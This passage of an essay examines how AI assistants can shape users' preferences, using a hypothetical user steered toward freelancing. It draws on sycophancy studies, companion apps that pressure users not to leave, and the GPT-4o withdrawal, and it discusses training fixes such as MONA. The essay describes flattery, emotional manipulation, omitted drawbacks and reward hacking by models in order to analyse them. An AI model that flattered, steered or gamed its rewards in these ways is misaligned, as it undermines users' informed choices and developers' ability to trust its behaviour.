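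Participants given the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Some called the flattering models "objective" or "fair".

This is the problem with the brochures in a different setting. Mara might ask the assistant about an argument with a client because she wants an outside view. If it tells her she was right, she becomes surer of both herself and the assistant. Her wish to consult it again then comes partly from its failure to give her that outside view.

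However, the experiments had no neutral model for comparison. The researchers used a critical model instead because they found that people often took neutral replies as support. We therefore can't tell how much of the 13% comes from flattery attracting people and how much from criticism driving them away. Participants also reported their intentions right after one conversation and may not have acted on them.

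Some companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, try to keep users from ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 goodbyes, the app replied with emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" or a hint that it had a selfie to show.

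In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. They also saw the replies as manipulative and said they were more likely to stop using the app.

An assistant that defers to its users should believe the user when she says she wants to leave, even if she then stays longer. A developer who treats time spent as evidence of what people want would count those extra minutes as a strong preference for staying, but she spent some of them telling the app off.

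### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced these issues when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users loved GPT-4o, whose flattery had caused trouble that April. Some protested that they had lost a tool they used for writing, and others described losing a friend.

Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days. Altman wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o. He also said it would be bad if someone wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to, which is the kind of conflict Parfit describes between a global preference and a daily one.

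OpenAI limited the reprieve in September, when it began passing some emotionally sensitive messages to a more cautious model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users protested again. By the end of the year, plaintiffs had also sued the company, blaming GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to give newer models a warmer style and more tone settings.

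The 0.1% figure understates the demand because people on the free plan couldn't choose GPT-4o and subscribers had to pick it over the default. Even so, 0.1% was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

One reading is that the August protesters deserved deference. They were adults who knew they were using software, and many could say exactly what they valued in it. A company had removed something from their daily lives overnight because it thought it had made something better. Attachment and satisfaction can go together. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion chatbots, found high levels of problematic use in a group labeled "fulfilled dependent" users, as well as in a lonelier group. Outsiders who dismiss such attachments may be judging a way of life they don't share.

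On the other reading, OpenAI was deferring to an attachment that GPT-4o's manner had helped create. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval, and it then sold access to the model for a monthly fee. If Kirk and colleagues are right, some of those users would have kept wanting the model after they began to enjoy it less.

The strength of the protests doesn't show which reading is right. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, even people with the cold versions grew sadder as the end approached, and people missed the warm versions more even though those had done them no measurable good. But people also grieve for things that were good for them. Distress at losing a model is evidence of how much the loss hurts, but little evidence of whether the person was better off with the model.

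OpenAI's interests don't settle the question either, because the company stood to gain both from deferring to its users in August and from overruling them in February. Restoring GPT-4o kept subscribers, while retiring it left fewer models to maintain and reduced the legal risk.

A better test would have compared people who lost the model with similar people who kept it. Such a comparison was almost possible in August, when free users lost GPT-4o but paying users got it back. But people who pay for a chatbot are probably already more attached to it, so comparing the two groups would have been unreliable without random assignment.

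Forced withdrawal does harm on either reading. In Parfit's example, it would be wrong to give the woman the drug, but it doesn't follow that he may cut off her supply once she is addicted, because she would be in severe pain within the hour. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions like grief. An isolated person may have only the assistant to talk to in the evening, and if she loses it, she may move to a product whose makers take less care. Nobody has measured these harms well. The month-long trials ended on a date participants knew from the start, which is a much gentler way to lose an assistant.

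This suggests treating existing users differently from new ones. If a company decides that a model creates unhealthy attachments, it can stop offering the model to new users at once and let people who already depend on it keep it for some months while they find something else. OpenAI divided users by whether they paid, which has little to do with how much they would suffer. In the end it gave them about two weeks' notice, which is short for someone who has talked to the model every day for a year.

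### What to do with the wish

The assistant can do as Mara asks with her invoices, since wanting to keep relying on it for them is like wanting to keep using a dishwasher.

Her approval of the brochure arrangement should count for more once something outside the assistant has tested it. Until then, the assistant shouldn't take her satisfaction as proof that the arrangement works. She could write one brochure in ten herself and ask a former colleague to compare it with the others, without saying which is hers. If hers is as good, she still has the skill and can judge what the assistant gives her. If it is much worse, she may still prefer to have the time, but she will know what she is giving up.

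When a user wants company, the assistant can be good company without trying to make her miss it. It shouldn't hint that it will be lonely, or hold back something interesting until she says goodbye. It also shouldn't turn cold to discourage her, since that would be another way of withdrawing. If she asks whether she is spending too much time with it, it should answer honestly and tell her that its developer benefits when she stays.

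Her preferences may still conflict. In January Mara says that she wants to write her own first drafts again. Later, with an hour until a deadline, she asks the assistant for a draft. The assistant should write it. Her January preference is global in Parfit's sense, but it was about how she works in general, and one draft on a bad day is compatible with it. By the fifteenth draft in a row, she is no longer working the way she said she wanted to, and the assistant can remind her of what she said in January and ask whether she still wants it. If she has changed her mind, it should drop the subject.

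## What can developers and assistants do about it?

Developers can change how they train assistants, what assistants store about users, and how assistants respond when someone like Mara asks for a resignation letter. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should treat users, so we can check what the companies already ask for.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

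*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. It treats the case differently if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities, as Mara did in January when she said she wanted to write her own first drafts again. It also asks Claude to voice any concerns while respecting a user's right to make decisions about her own life, so Claude should write the resignation letter.

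The reflection test depends only on whether Mara would approve of her reliance, not on what produced the approval, so it is open to the laundering objection. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This disclosure test should catch an assistant that deliberately steered Mara to improve its ratings. But her assistant would probably pass, because it made every suggestion openly, and when it mentioned freelancing for the fortieth time it may have had no record of the first thirty-nine. The test would be more useful if the developers applied it to the whole seven months and asked whether they would be comfortable showing Mara how often the assistant had mentioned freelancing.

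OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The foundational value is faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

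These two values could conflict if a model acted as though it knew what a user really wanted. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's answer, which is that the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email and help her think about it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. For Mara, this means that the assistant can't withhold the letter because it expects her to regret it. It also shouldn't have told her in May, "Since you've decided to go freelance", when it had only predicted that she would.

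Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example seems to have this weakness too. Most people calm down by the next morning, whereas Mara has wanted to leave for months.

The Spec also has new rules on memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference. It also shouldn't use information merely because it is available. If a user asks how it used her information, it should answer fully and accurately. If the assistant had followed these rules in March, it wouldn't have turned "sounds lovely" into "User wants to freelance", and it would have had less reason to mention freelancing in an answer about pensions.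 By September, though, Mara was saying herself that independence mattered more to her than a steady salary. Under these rules, that counts as something she said, even if she was repeating the assistant.

Neither company seems to have a separate rule for wants that its own assistant produced. OpenAI has a principled reason for not letting models judge users' wants too freely. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which it published before the reorganisation, argues that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. But a rule about wants the assistant helped form would only require the assistant to check its own earlier advice, without OpenAI having to judge whether freelancing is good.

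The companies' models don't always behave as the documents intend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released that update, so adding a rule about preferences the assistant helped form wouldn't be enough without changes to training.

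### Taking the reward out of influence

Developers could estimate how much a system would change people's preferences and penalise it for doing so. In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed this for recommender systems. They trained a model on records of past users to predict how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender. The recommender lost reward when these predictions moved away from a path they considered safe, such as how preferences would develop without the system's interference. In simulations, the recommender avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

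Roughly, the training objective becomes

Σ rₜ(θₜ) − k Σ d(θₜ, θₜ⁰)

where θₜ is the user's predicted state, θₜ⁰ is her state on the safe path, d is the distance between them, and k sets how heavily the distance counts.

In the earlier invented figures, helping Mara with her current job got 60 thumbs up per 100 conversations, while steering her got 40 per 100 for the first ten conversations and 70 per 100 after that. With a single penalty of 10 thumbs up, steering scores lower than helping over 100 conversations, 57 to 60. Over 1,000 conversations, however, steering still scores higher, 687 to 600, so a one-time penalty is eventually outweighed. A penalty of 0.15 thumbs up in every conversation after her preferences have shifted would lower the later rate from 70 per 100 to 55, and steering would score lower than helping over any number of conversations.

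The penalty needs to recur for as long as the change lasts, which is why it would punish a good teacher. It also works only on the preferences that the developer measures. If the developer tracks only how much Mara values independence, training could still favour making her more impatient with her manager, which might have the same result. Preferences are easier to measure for a recommender, where a preference can be a tendency to click on certain topics, than for an assistant that people can talk to about anything.

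Another approach stops rewarding the system for changes in the user instead of penalising them, so there is no penalty to tune. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed it in 2022. A reply can affect Mara's ratings directly, because she finds it useful, or indirectly, by changing what she wants so that she rates later replies more highly. The developer marks her preferences as a "delicate" part of the world and trains the system only on the direct effect, scoring each reply as Mara would have if the assistant hadn't changed her. Without the assistant's influence, Mara would never warm to freelancing, so steering earns 40 in 100 however long it goes on, and helping earns 60.

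This removes the incentive to change her but doesn't stop the assistant from changing her by accident. Suppose that even the unpersuaded Mara slightly prefers freelancing suggestions to tips for her current job, and gives them a thumbs up 62 times in 100. Training would then favour the suggestions because she likes them, and seven months of them might still change what she wants. The method suits preferences that stay stable unless something is deliberately changing them, and Mara's may not have been that stable.

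The method also requires ratings the user would have given if the assistant hadn't influenced their preferences, and nobody can collect those. A developer could approximate them by asking new users to rate the assistant's replies, or by hiring reviewers who have never discussed their own jobs with it.

In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind that included Farquhar tested a related but more practical method called MONA. It trains a model on the score for each step alone, but a reviewer sets that score with the step's long-term consequences in mind. In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a program and then write the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this. In Mara's case, a reviewer would mark down an answer about pensions that ended with a plug for freelancing, and training would not take into account whether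 the plug led to better ratings in September.

How well MONA works depends heavily on the reviewer. If Mara does the reviewing, a flattering reply can still win her approval immediately. An outside reviewer who sees one answer at a time may find a remark about freelancing reasonable, so they would need to know how often the assistant had already made it. The experiments on selection between agents suggest that the company can also undo the benefit by releasing whichever version brings the most people back.

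The simplest option is to remove the worst conversations from the training data, but when Williams and colleagues tried this, the model only switched from lying to subtler steering.

None of these methods fully solves the problem, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective does. They point out that people already live with similar impossibility results, such as those about combining different people's preferences into one decision. A developer can still remove the largest incentives to influence users' preferences and then test how much influence remains. One way is to randomly give some users a version that makes fewer unprompted suggestions, then ask both groups months later what they want.

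### Better notes

Memory systems usually lose track of where a preference came from when they write the first note. A provenance label would record it at that point, while the conversation is still available. Mara's notes might look like this:

| Month | What the assistant stores | Who raised it first | What she had asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Said freelancing "sounds lovely" | Assistant | Her manager |
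| July | Wants two days a week without meetings | Mara | Her calendar |
| September | Says independence matters more than a steady salary | Assistant | An evening course |

The third column shows which statements followed a suggestion from the assistant, which OpenAI's distinction between statements and inferences leaves out. Mara made all three statements herself, but two of them followed such suggestions. The assistant could then follow a rule never to bring up a subject unprompted merely because of a note that began with its own suggestion. Mara could still ask about freelancing, and the assistant would answer in full.

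The closest tests of this idea, by Huang and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues, used artificial problems. They suggest that models can learn to discount repeated claims but can also discount them too much. A label should therefore make the assistant more careful with Mara's September statement, but the assistant should still consider her reasons.

Labels can be wrong, because the same model that made the suggestion may also write the label. Suppose Mara complained that she never gets to decide anything at work, and the assistant replied that freelancers do. It isn't obvious which of them raised the idea of freelancing. Labels also miss what the assistant left out. In Mara's case, the assistant hardly mentioned sick pay, which may have mattered more than what it suggested.

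An expiry date would make old notes lapse unless something confirmed them. This should help when a person's life changes and she doesn't think to tell the assistant. The period should depend on the note, since a nut allergy shouldn't expire after three months but an interest in freelancing probably should. However, the assistant could end up renewing its own notes. If "is interested in freelancing" lasts 90 days from the last time Mara agreed with it, and she agrees whenever the assistant mentions freelancing each fortnight, the note never expires. Only something she says without prompting should extend it.

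The page where users review their notes could also show how often the user and the assistant each raised a topic. Mara might see that the assistant had raised freelancing 40 times and the value of her pension twice, while she had raised freelancing 6 times. She couldn't easily learn this by rereading seven months of chats. The count is only a rough guide to the assistant's influence, since one long, enthusiastic answer can influence her more than ten passing remarks. Few people will open the page, so the assistant should mention the count when she is about to make a large decision.

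### What the assistant can say to Mara

Suppose Mara writes, "Can you draft my resignation letter? A month's notice, and please keep it friendly." The assistant drafts it and adds underneath:

"Before you send it, I should tell you that I've brought up freelancing about forty times since March, often when you'd asked about something else, and I hardly mentioned that you'd lose your sick pay and your employer's pension contributions. If you'd like to check the decision, which would you choose today out of staying, asking for a raise, moving to another employer and going freelance, and why? It might also help to talk to somebody who tried freelancing and went back to a salary."

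Mara answers that she has five months' savings, that a former colleague has promised her two days' work a week, and that she has already priced a private pension. The assistant replies, "That all makes sense. The letter's ready, but it's worth checking whether your contract requires more than a month's notice." It adds her reasons to its notes and doesn't bring the matter up again.

She might instead have written, "Honestly, if anyone else let me write my own copy, I'd go there." The assistant would still leave her the letter, but it could also offer to help her look for a job like that.

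Mara gets the letter at once, without having to justify herself. This works because she still decides whether to send it. If she asked an assistant with access to her email to resign for her, it should tell her about its earlier advice before sending anything. OpenAI uses a similar rule for payments, according to KIberblick. In the Spec's example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

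Each part of the assistant's note can go wrong, and disclosure can even make people more likely to follow biased advice. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. Later experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues found that disclosure can also pressure people to comply, because ignoring the advice then looks like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from somebody else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

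Those advisers were human, and people may feel less need to be polite to software. Still, the findings suggest that the app should show the count of suggestions outside the conversation, and that the assistant should disclose its earlier advice without repeating it.

Asking again in neutral terms makes Mara compare the options directly, which she may never have done if the assistant had always discussed freelancing without the alternatives. But no wording is perfectly neutral. People may favour the first or last option in a list, so a developer should vary the order between users. Asking for her reasons also has limits, since people in the choice-blindness experiments gave good reasons for choices they hadn't made. Her savings and the two days' work are better evidence because they are facts outside the conversation that the assistant didn't supply.

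The assistant could also make the best case for staying. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students with strong views on the death penalty to assess studies of whether it deters murder. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them favouring studies that supported their own side. Asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite helped much more. The assistant could similarly ask Mara what she would have thought of its advice if it had spent the summer praising her pension.

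If the assistant argued at length for staying, it might just talk Mara into the opposite preference, since language models are persuasive when they argue for either side. She would have another preference that the assistant had helped to produce, this one formed in ten minutes instead of seven months. It seems better for the assistant to state the two or three facts it left out and stop there.

If the assistant suggests talking to freelancers, it should also suggest talking to people who gave up freelancing, who are harder to find. A second chatbot may be less independent than it looks if its developer trained it in a similar way. Some people have nobody suitable to ask, and the assistant shouldn't make them wait for their letter because of that.

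Waiting can help with decisions that people make in a bad mood. For a similar reason, EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases. Mara may not be able to withdraw her resignation, so any pause has to come before she sends the letter. The assistant could offer to save the draft until Monday. If she says no, or if she has to give notice by Friday, it should drop the idea.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination on people whose preferences an assistant had helped form over several months. A developer could randomly vary the note under the resignation letter, then ask people a year later whether they regretted their decision, including those who changed their minds and stayed. It would be a mistake to measure only how many people still resign, because the note could lower that number by frightening people into staying.

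### How much checking is enough

An assistant that wrote such a note under every request would be unbearable. A check is worth making if

q × h × L > c

where q is the chance that the user's want depends on a flaw in the assistant's advice, h is the chance that the check would reveal the flaw in time, L is the loss that she couldn't undo, and c is what the check costs her in time and irritation. The assistant's share in the want enters through q. If it never advised her on the subject, q is zero.

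Suppose a mistaken resignation would cost Mara £8,000 that she couldn't get back, and the assistant puts q at 10% and h at 25%. The check is then worth £200 on average, which easily justifies reading a few sentences. If she wants to book an evening course and would lose a £10 deposit, the same check is worth 25 pence, so the assistant should just book it. Asking five more questions about her resignation might raise h from 25% to 30%, which would add £40, but nine users in ten don't need those questions.

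The assistant can't know these figures with any precision, and money is a poor measure of a decision like leaving a partner. The formula is mainly useful for showing when a check isn't needed, because the product is small if any one of q, h and L is close to zero. A rough version would be enough in practice:

| The decision | The assistant had little or no part in the want | The assistant had a large part |
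|---|---|---|
| Small or easy to undo | Do it | Do it, and don't treat it as a lasting preference |
| Large, but possible to undo | Mention any important fact she may have missed | Also correct its own errors and omissions |
| Large and hard to undo | Mention the facts, and confirm before acting for her | Also disclose its earlier advice, ask once in neutral terms, and suggest another adviser |

To judge how much it shaped a preference, the assistant could look at who raised the idea first, how often the assistant returned to the subject unprompted, and how much of what the user now says is new. The assistant should treat the preference as more the user's own as she adds her own experience.

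This rule could give developers a reason not to keep records, since an assistant with no record of its suggestions would seem to have had no influence on the user's preferences. If the developer chose not to keep records, the assistant should treat its influence as unknown instead of zero. If Mara switched memory off, the assistant can give her only the facts it would give anyone.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

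The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

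Most ordinary advice fails at least one of these conditions. Mara could see every suggestion about freelancing, and each may have been true. The assistant's silence about sick pay left her less informed, but it would be hard to call that purposeful manipulation if nobody intended it and training hadn't favoured it. She may also be better off as a freelancer, in which case there is no significant harm. These limits seem sensible, since a broader ban could easily cover careers advice and doctors' recommendations.

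The ban can apply even if the provider didn't intend the harm, as the Act's preamble makes clear. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better human feedback. The model trained on simulated users learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking, and a model that did the same to real people could therefore fall under the ban.

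Proving a breach in a case like Mara's would still be very hard, because somebody would have to show that she wouldn't have resigned otherwise, and her chat history can't show that. The ban also covers effects on groups of people. A regulator could compare users who received different versions of an assistant, but it would need the developer's records.
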